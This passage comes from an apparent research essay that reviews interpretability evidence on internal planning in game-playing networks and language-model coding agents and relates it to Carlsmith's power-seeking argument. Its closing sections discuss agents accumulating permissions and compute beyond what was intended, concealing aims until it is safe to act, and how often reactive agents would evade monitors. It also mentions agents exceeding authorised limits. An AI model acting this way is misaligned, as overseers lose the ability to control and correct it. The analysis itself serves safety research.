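*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the network's weights, suggests that the network can build, prune and choose between routes without scoring each complete plan. Some activations at each square directly represent the direction in which a box or the agent will move. Learned weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its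 last few steps. When two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

### More computation with no new information

Guez and colleagues also tested whether extra computation before the first move helps the network. At the start of each level, they made it process the same board for up to 10 extra steps, during which its actions had no effect. This raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

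The decoded plans show why the extra steps helped. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that plans became longer and more accurate during these steps. Six of them raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network solved some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box on those levels onto a target about four steps too early, before it had a plan for the rest. Mistakes in Sokoban can be permanent, so acting on an unfinished plan can make a level unsolvable.

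The network had learned to gain planning time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step carried a small penalty. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and the decoded plan improved faster during them than at other times. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

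The benefit from extra time also appeared during training at the same time as the plans. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps. The copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately tended to gain more from extra time.

This suggests a better behavioural test of internal planning than the search gain. If extra computation raises the chance of choosing the better action from $p$ to $p'$, the toy model gives

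$$\text{gain from extra computation} = (p' - p)D.$$

This formula doesn't include $q$, so a poor ranker can't obscure the effect. Reactive correction can't produce the effect, because the network gets no new observations during the extra steps. A habit that maps a position directly to a move wouldn't improve with repetition.

The gain still depends on $D$, so bad choices in the task have to lead to worse results. A positive result could also occur without planning, because information spreads across the board over several updates in these networks, and extra updates might just help the network recognise the position. The link between computation and planning is convincing in Sokoban largely because the probes show a plan improving at the same time.

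Finding no gain from extra computation is less informative than finding one. Leela's network has a fixed number of layers and runs once per position, so it cannot use extra steps, yet it looks ahead. The gain can also shrink as a network improves. In Sokoban, the benefit of extra time on medium levels slowly declined late in training, while on hard levels it levelled off. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had learned when to stop and think on medium levels. A skilled planner might therefore gain little from extra computation on tasks it already handles well.

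An experimenter could run a version of this test on a coding agent by making it act without a chain of thought, both with and without meaningless filler text to process first. The filler would add computation without adding facts about the code or room for written planning. If it improved performance on tasks where mistakes can't be undone, that would be some evidence of internal planning. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the model may never have learned to use such text.

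### How far the comparison carries

These networks play games in small, closed environments. The Sokoban levels have an 8-by-8 playing area and four boxes, and in both games the player can see everything that matters. A coding agent sees only the files it has opened, so to look ahead it must guess at hidden facts as well as follow known rules.

The rules are also unusually easy for a network to learn. In Sokoban, what happens to a square depends on its neighbours, and the network can apply the same learned weights at every position on the board. A code repository has no comparable rule that predicts the effect of every edit. Even in Sokoban, when Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards, it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16, no matter how much computing time it had.

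Each network also trained on a single game, which may have rewarded lookahead far more consistently than the mix of tasks a language model learns from. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Jenner and colleagues say their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

The layout of the networks also made the plans easier to find, because researchers knew to look for a future chess move at its landing square. Nobody knows in advance where a language model would represent an interval test that it predicts will fail, so a failed search for such a plan would be much weaker evidence that the plan is absent.

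## Evidence of planning inside language models

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), the model's activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "a powerful habit". This is internal planning, because the activations represented a later word and influenced the words leading up to it. The evidence is also direct, since it doesn't depend on the size of the gains from explicit search.

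### A two-part definition

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They say that a model engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a future word or concept that does two things:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the very next word.
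- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned one fit.

The second condition is harder to meet. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably didn't influence that word.

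Hanna and Ameisen also argue that predicting a model's later words from its activations isn't enough to show that it plans. The same method could work on a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no planning.

### Why the model writes "an"

Their main example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should complete with "an accountant". The article comes first, but the right choice depends on the noun. To trace how the model chooses, they used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of each layer's computation as a set of features. Ideally, each feature responds to a single concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the process runs as follows:

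1. The description activates features for "accountant".
2. These activate features that promote the start of that word, "acc".
3. These in turn activate features that control the choice between "a" and "an".
4. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen tested this account by changing the planning features. Setting them to zero made the model less likely to write "an" where it had correctly done so. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the default.

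When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained, the interventions had much weaker effects. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" features directly promote "an". The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this kind of explanation is less plausible for their second task, in which the model reads "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to work out that the answer is 1 before it can choose "is" over "are". Smaller models could do the subtraction but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

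The ability grew with model size. The two smallest models always chose "a", the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes chose "an", and the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The middle two had similar planning features, but far fewer of these features were active when the models made mistakes.

### Little planning in couplets

The Qwen3 models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest model completed about 60% of the couplets with a perfect rhyme, but usually started the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the required sound from the end of the first line and picked a word to match.

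To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the models' features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had, so there was little sign of backward planning. The exceptions were mostly short phrases, such as "in the night", where a feature for the last word was active slightly early.

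They conclude that planning several words ahead is rare even in the largest model they studied and that the models learn separate mechanisms for different tasks. Planning in grammar or verse is therefore weak evidence that models plan in software work.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning. If a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", it still continues from the correct "an" in the training text. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from its mistakes, which may encourage planning more. Developers train many coding agents this way, so they might plan more than the Qwen3 results suggest, but nobody has shown that they do.

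### Planning in short programs

Nainani and colleagues studied code as well as verse, using Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Like Hanna and Ameisen, they use two criteria for planning. First, a feature must promote a word that the model will write later. Second, suppressing that feature early must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word. If suppression removes the later word only when applied immediately before it, they call the behaviour improvisation.

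The analysis covered 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version of the model solved. Of these, 13 (22%) were classed as planned, 11 (18%) were classed as improvised, and the other 36 (60%) were left unclassified. On the carrot couplet, Gemma ended its line with "a crunchy habit" and showed no sign of having planned that ending.

In one exercise, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the first line of code. Suppressing the feature made the model start a different program, which never sorted the digits and failed the tests.

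Another example is less convincing. In a task to find the n-th tetrahedral number, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for a "2" in the formula to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. Gemma processes the prompt from left to right, and "find" comes before "tetrahedral", so the activations at "find" can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature may only have changed how the model processed the rest of the prompt.

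The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Nainani and colleagues think instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan, although the planned exercises may just have been harder. On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the right formula. A model can therefore plan internally and still choose a bad plan.

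### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A probe can find information about upcoming text that has no effect on what the model does. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) demonstrates this in a study of couplets in 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break before the second line.

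To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. They did the same at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the second line then ended with the new rhyme.

| Model | Replaced at the last word (%) | Replaced at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
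| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. The rate for the 11 smaller models was at most 7%. These models seem to look back at the rhyming word when they need it, even though their activations at the line break may contain the same information. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain. It measured only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show that Gemma chose the earlier words to fit the rhyme.

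The same caution applies to studies that only measure what the activations contain. In *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024), 7-billion-parameter models rearranged coloured blocks in six steps. At the first step, a probe identified the block involved in the sixth step with 51% accuracy. But the prompt described the final arrangement, so some of that accuracy may have come from the model's representation of the goal.

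*Internal Planning in Language Models* measures the mutual information between a summary of a model's activations before it starts writing and summaries of its activations at later words. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The models were small, and each learned a single task. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten words. For paths through a graph, it stayed high, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first. How far ahead a model's activations carry information therefore depends on the task, so finding a short horizon on easy bug fixes wouldn't rule out a longer one on other work.

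These models also retained information about alternatives they didn't choose. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy. With standard training, when the paths were short, the activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. When the paths were long, they contained 1.45 times as much. One would expect this from a model that considers several options, but this correlation doesn't show that the model compared the two correct paths.

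### From words to an agent's actions

These findings are far from showing that frontier coding agents plan internally. The planned items are single words or short pieces of code, and most of the models are small or old.

Writing a couplet also involves a different kind of prediction from coding. A model that plans to use "accountant" in a couplet can carry out the plan by writing the word, whatever the environment does. A coding agent that expects the interval test to pass may be wrong, because the result depends on code it hasn't written and may not have read.

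Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to agent work in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weights reasoning model from OpenAI, navigated a grid one move at a time. Probes recovered a rough map and some of the model's later moves from its activations. The activations contained more information about later moves before the model wrote its reasoning than afterwards, when they mainly encoded the next move. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded information, but this doesn't establish that the information guided them. The agent could also see the whole grid. Seeing only part of it would be closer to a coding agent's situation, and Arghal and colleagues observed that even frontier models did poorly and often backtracked under that condition.

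The most relevant study is *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). It covers 22,714 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro by two medium-sized open-weights models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, running in mini-SWE-agent. After each edit, Silva and colleagues recorded whether the code parsed, passed the benchmark's tests, failed fewer tests than at the start, or broke a test that had passed before. They then trained probes to predict these properties from the model's activations and evaluated the probes on held-out tasks.

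The best probe for whether the current code was fully correct reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning it scored a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one 83% of the time. The best probe for newly broken tests reached 0.75, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.5, which is chance. Other probes were tested on predicting the state of the code up to 50 steps ahead, and they beat chance up to about 25 steps. Silva and colleagues call this distance the agent's latent programming horizon.

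A horizon of 25 steps sounds like strong evidence of foresight, but a probe could achieve it in other ways:

- The median attempt had 52 steps, while the median number of edits was two. The code's status stays the same until the next edit, so a probe that recognises the current status can often predict the later one. Predicting when failing code will start to pass would be a harder test.
- Attempts on the same task usually have the same outcome, as Srinivasan and colleagues found. A probe could recognise an easy task and predict success without representing any particular edit.
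- The agent may already have described its next edits in its chain of thought, in which case the probe could be detecting a written plan.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a design that addresses the second problem. It tests how well a probe trained on activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns separates successful from failed attempts at the same task. It also compares the probe with a simple baseline that uses only the length of the attempt so far. Even a probe that passes this test might be detecting information that the agent doesn't use.

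### Altering the predicted outcome

A decisive experiment would decode the outcome an agent predicts before it acts, alter that prediction, and test whether the action changes accordingly. In similar experiments on Sokoban, the agent followed the new route after its planned route was edited. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a coding agent.

With the duration bug, it could work like this:

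1. Turn off the agent's chain of thought and pause it once it has read the relevant code, before it edits anything.
2. Use a probe to read whether the activations represent that repairing the helper will change the interval function's results. The probe's training data should come from other repositories and include different edits to the same code. Otherwise, it might learn to detect how promising the attempt is, or which edit the agent has already chosen.
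3. Shift the activations until the probe reads the opposite prediction, and let the agent continue.
4. As controls, make random shifts of the same size, and shifts that alter a prediction irrelevant to the bug.

If the agent then stops repairing the helper, the cause might still be a weakened habit of fixing shared code. To separate these explanations, the experimenter could use two versions of the bug report, one with instructions to correct intervals as well as durations, and the other with instructions to leave interval results unchanged because another program relies on them. The table shows how often the agent should repair the helper after the shift, compared with before.

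| What the shift altered | Intervals must be corrected | Intervals must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction that guides the choice | Less often | More often |
| A habit of repairing shared code | Less often | Less often |
| Information the agent doesn't use | No change | No change |

If the shift removes the agent's prediction that the repair will affect intervals, the agent should become less likely to make the repair in the first version and more likely to make it in the second. If the repair were a habit, its likelihood would change in the same direction in both. The experimenter should also ask the altered model which functions call the helper. If it can no longer name them, the shift has removed a fact about the code, which could produce the same pattern as altering a prediction.

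The pattern in the first row, with the facts intact, would be strong evidence of internal planning on this task. A null result would be much weaker evidence against it, because the model might store the prediction in several places, or the probe might have found a copy that the model doesn't use, as it did at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

Only the developers of closed frontier models can run this experiment on them. Anyone with enough computing power could start with the two open-weights models that Silva and colleagues studied. But if planning improves with scale, as it did in Qwen3, not finding it in these models would be weak evidence that larger agents lack it.

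## What the power-seeking argument requires of a coding agent

A coding agent could meet the planning condition in Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI even if experiments like these found no internal planning in it. The condition concerns what a system does with plans, and depends very little on where in the system the planning happens.

### Where planning enters the argument

The argument has six premises. The first is that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build systems with three properties:

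- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

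The other premises are that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, that some will seek power in very harmful ways, that this will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

Planning matters because it can lead an agent with a bad objective to seek power. Power helps with almost any objective, so an agent that works out how to reach its objective will often find reasons to gain power.

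A coding agent could plan well without strategic awareness. In the duration example, it could use a model of only the repository to predict that repairing the helper will also fix intervals. Carlsmith says something similar about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plans with a model of only the board. To be strategically aware, the coding agent would need to understand what would happen if it had more computing power, or if someone tried to switch it off, about as well as people do, and use that understanding in its plans. Evidence that an agent plans its bug fixes therefore supports only one of the three properties.

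### What counts as planning

Carlsmith's main example of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The person uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes to pick actions whose outcomes rate highly. A system qualifies if it does something close enough to this that we can predict its behaviour on the same basis. He doesn't require any particular algorithm or form of representation.

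He also doesn't assume that the system plans in all circumstances. A coding agent could fix most bugs by habit and plan only before a database migration that it can't undo, and an average search gain over a whole benchmark could easily miss that planning. He allows the planning to be episodic, starting and ending with each task, so an agent with no aims between attempts still counts. He also allows the planner to be made of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself. And it may be hard, he says, to tell whether a system is planning at all.

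The condition still excludes thermostats. It also excludes systems that only generate plans, such as a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless they generate those plans in order to choose outputs that promote their objectives.

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith draws this distinction more sharply, separating the capability for agentic planning from behaviour that planning drives. The dangerous cases he focuses on require both on the specific occasion when the AI seeks power. An agent that plans its bug fixes but acquires extra permissions out of habit would not meet this stricter requirement.

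### Three ways to draw the boundary

The answer for a given coding agent depends on whether "the system" means the network's activations, the network with its chain of thought, or the whole agent with its scaffold.

| How the agent chooses | Activations alone | With chain of thought | Whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal planning | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Written planning only | Doesn't | Meets it | Meets it |
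| Lookahead only from the scaffold's search | Doesn't | Doesn't | Meets it |
| Habit or reactive correction only | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't |

The second row assumes that the written comparison actually guides the choice. Otherwise, the text is only a generated plan.

Carlsmith's example of a planner made of parts is a system that does a chief executive's strategic planning. One component predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, another generates plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. None of these components needs to have higher earnings as its own objective, but together they plan in pursuit of it. A coding agent with a critic that ranks its actions is much simpler. It is arguably close enough to count as a planner made of parts, though it looks ahead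 from only one action at a time.

MuZero is on his list of agentic planners because it plans with a learned model, however little its search adds at test time.

The size of the search gain is therefore a poor test of his first premise. A small gain might mean that the network already plans, while a large gain from a search that supplies real lookahead would mean that the network and its search together do something close to planning. Showing that small gains don't imply internal planning would not refute the premise, and neither would finding no internal planning. It would count more against the premise if capable agents turned out to work entirely by habit and reactive correction, as in the last row of the table.

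Even that would be limited evidence, since the premise is about what becomes possible by 2070. Carlsmith originally gave this premise a probability of about 65% and the full argument about 5%, though he later raised the figure for the full argument to more than 10%. That figure is the product of the premises' probabilities, each given the ones before it. Lowering the first premise from 65% to 60% and leaving the others alone would reduce the original 5% to about 4.6%.

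### Where the location of planning matters

Oversight depends heavily on where the planning happens. Overseers can log and read the candidate actions in a scaffold's search, and usually the chain of thought as well, before anything runs. A plan in the activations can be seen only with a working probe, and written reasoning may leave out part of what drives the choice. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith suggests that if developers could filter the plans an AI considers, they might be able to remove the dangerous ones. Developers can do this in a scaffold's search by deleting a candidate from a list, but nobody knows how to do it reliably in a network's activations.

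Carlsmith points out in the 2021 report that people can also do some of the work in a modular system, including oversight. He thinks there may be pressure to automate this work too, as people become the slowest component.

Where planning happens also affects whether an agent can foresee consequences without feedback. A tree search that runs a branch and then backtracks based on the result doesn't help when the first run does permanent damage. A critic that scores actions before they run can still help, and so can written planning, unless the scaffold switches reasoning off. Internal planning requires neither a critic nor written reasoning. This matters because Carlsmith thinks agentic planning is especially useful in complex, unfamiliar environments with few opportunities for trial and error. Matched tasks with and without rollback would test for this kind of foresight.

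How far ahead an agent can plan depends partly on what carries over between sessions. A network's activations don't carry over, so a coding agent with a plan that takes weeks has to write it down or work it out again each session. Long plans may therefore be easier for overseers to find than short ones. Carlsmith also requires what he calls execution coherence, meaning the AI later carries out the plan it chose instead of abandoning it for other priorities.

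He treats caring about distant outcomes as a condition on an AI's motivations, separate from its ability to see far ahead. His example is a coding task due in ten minutes. Extra computing power might help in principle, but the agent may not have time to get it and use it. An agent with excellent foresight that cares only about finishing the current task would have little reason to pursue large amounts of power.

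### Gaining power without foresight

Researchers disagree about whether an agent without foresight could be dangerous in the way Carlsmith describes. One view is that the agent only needs to persist and correct problems as they arise. Suppose an agent's tests run out of memory, so it requests a larger machine. A later task fails because the agent lacks a permission, so it requests it. After hundreds of tasks, the agent has far more computing power and access than anyone meant to give it, though each request only responded to the latest obstacle.

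An experiment described in Carlsmith's report gives this view some support. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to take ramps away before the seekers could use them, although both teams were rewarded only for hiding or finding. Carlsmith considers it unclear how much planning to attribute to the agents. Agents can evidently learn to control resources through trial and error during training, whether or not they foresee why it helps.

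The opposing view is that the most worrying behaviour requires anticipation. To conceal an aim until it is safe to act, an agent has to predict how people would respond if they found out. It can't learn this by trial and error, because a failed attempt would reveal the aim. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the 2025 essay, defines an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over.

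A defender of the first view could reply that the feedback may come during training. If training penalises an agent for an unwanted aim only when overseers detect it, the agent might learn to hide the aim out of habit. But that habit would be tied to the signs of oversight the agent met in training, so it would be unreliable against a new kind of monitoring.

Suppose overseers notice each unauthorised step with probability 0.1 and stop the agent when they do. A reactive agent, which does not anticipate detection, would get through ten such steps 35% of the time and fifty steps only 0.5% of the time. An agent that can predict which steps would be noticed can avoid them and do much better. But if a thousand reactive agents each attempted fifty steps, about five would still complete them all.

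Reactive agents could plausibly do a lot of damage by accumulating access, especially in large numbers, but it is harder to see how they would permanently disempower humanity, because that requires overcoming people who have noticed the problem and are trying to fix it. Carlsmith similarly says that AI systems that don't seek power may cause serious harm but won't try to keep the power they have when people move to stop them. He also considers restating his argument in terms of how trained behaviour generalises, with less reliance on agency, but thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on something like agentic planning.

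### A proof about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a sufficiently broad set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This result seems to bear directly on whether capable agents plan.

In their setting, $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a maximum failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, it succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability of the best possible agent. For $n$ above 1, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then construct estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ that satisfy

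$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for $n = 51$ and 0.03 for $n = 501$. Agents that fail less often, or achieve deeper goals, must contain more accurate models.

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose, for example, that an unreliable software test passes 70% of the time. The agent takes action A first if it is aiming for at most $k$ passes in ten runs, and action B if it is aiming for more than $k$. With $k = 6$, it should choose B, which succeeds 65% of the time. With $k = 7$, it should choose A, which succeeds 62% of the time. An observer can infer from this switch alone that the pass rate is near 0.7.

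This doesn't show that the agent plans when it acts. It could look up each choice in a stored table, perhaps learned by trial and error, with B for every $k$ up to 6 and A from 7 onwards. The table encodes the pass rate, but the agent never simulates a test run. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning.

The deep goals in the proof also need much less foresight than their depth suggests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent only has to reason about its first choice. After that, it can achieve the goals optimally by acting at random, because there is no time limit and random actions eventually reach the right state.

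The theorem's assumptions limit what it can establish about coding agents. The environment must have finitely many states, fixed probabilities, and a route from every state to every other. The agent must see the whole state and choose deterministically. Cifuentes removes these last two requirements for agents with a failure rate below one half, but the goals still refer to the true state. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying world. Requiring a route between all states is a bigger problem here because it rules out permanent mistakes, and foresight matters most on tasks where those are possible, like the database migration without a snapshot.

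The competence requirement is also demanding, though it may be stricter than necessary. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely on some goals, as long as they performed well on average.

The theorem exempts myopic agents, which are competent only at goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent needn't have learned the transition probabilities. The theorem classifies agents by the goals they can achieve, regardless of how they choose their actions, so a reactive coding agent that reliably achieves long sequences of goals is not myopic, even if it never looks ahead. Such an agent would have a world model but would not plan. The theorem therefore supports, under strong assumptions, the part of Carlsmith's condition about having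 a model, but not the part about using the model to choose actions.

### Are language-model agents planners?

Carlsmith himself raises an objection to treating language models as planners. In the 2025 essay, he says that a language model asked for a business plan may write a decent one, but it isn't choosing its words by predicting their consequences and comparing how much it prefers those consequences. A coding agent could likewise write a four-step plan and then act from habit.

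He replies that people don't always act on plans either, and that existing AI agents already meet several of his conditions at least weakly, including planning-driven behaviour. He doesn't support this judgement with experiments. The judgement is plausible for agents that revise a written plan and then act on the revision, but confirming it would take an experiment that edits the plan.

Another objection is that success at a task is poor evidence for how a system does it. In 2021, Carlsmith noted that one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, yet it was unclear whether models like GPT-3 did any. He thinks predictions that AI will need the same capabilities as people for a given task have a poor record. This warning still applies to modern coding agents, even though they do far more than GPT-3 could. Carlsmith still expects AI systems that plan, mainly because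 planning is useful and so developers will want systems that can do it. He adds that it would be a substantial source of comfort if systems with planning and strategic awareness turned out not to be uniquely useful.

One of the six existential-risk researchers interviewed for *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) expected that the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. Hadshar found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking and judged the empirical evidence weaker than the conceptual arguments. Developers have since reported incidents in which autonomous agents acted outside their authorised limits, so the 2023 assessment is out of date. But an agent can exceed its limits through persistence, habit or planning, so an incident report supports Carlsmith's condition only if it includes evidence that the agent chose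 its actions for their predicted consequences.
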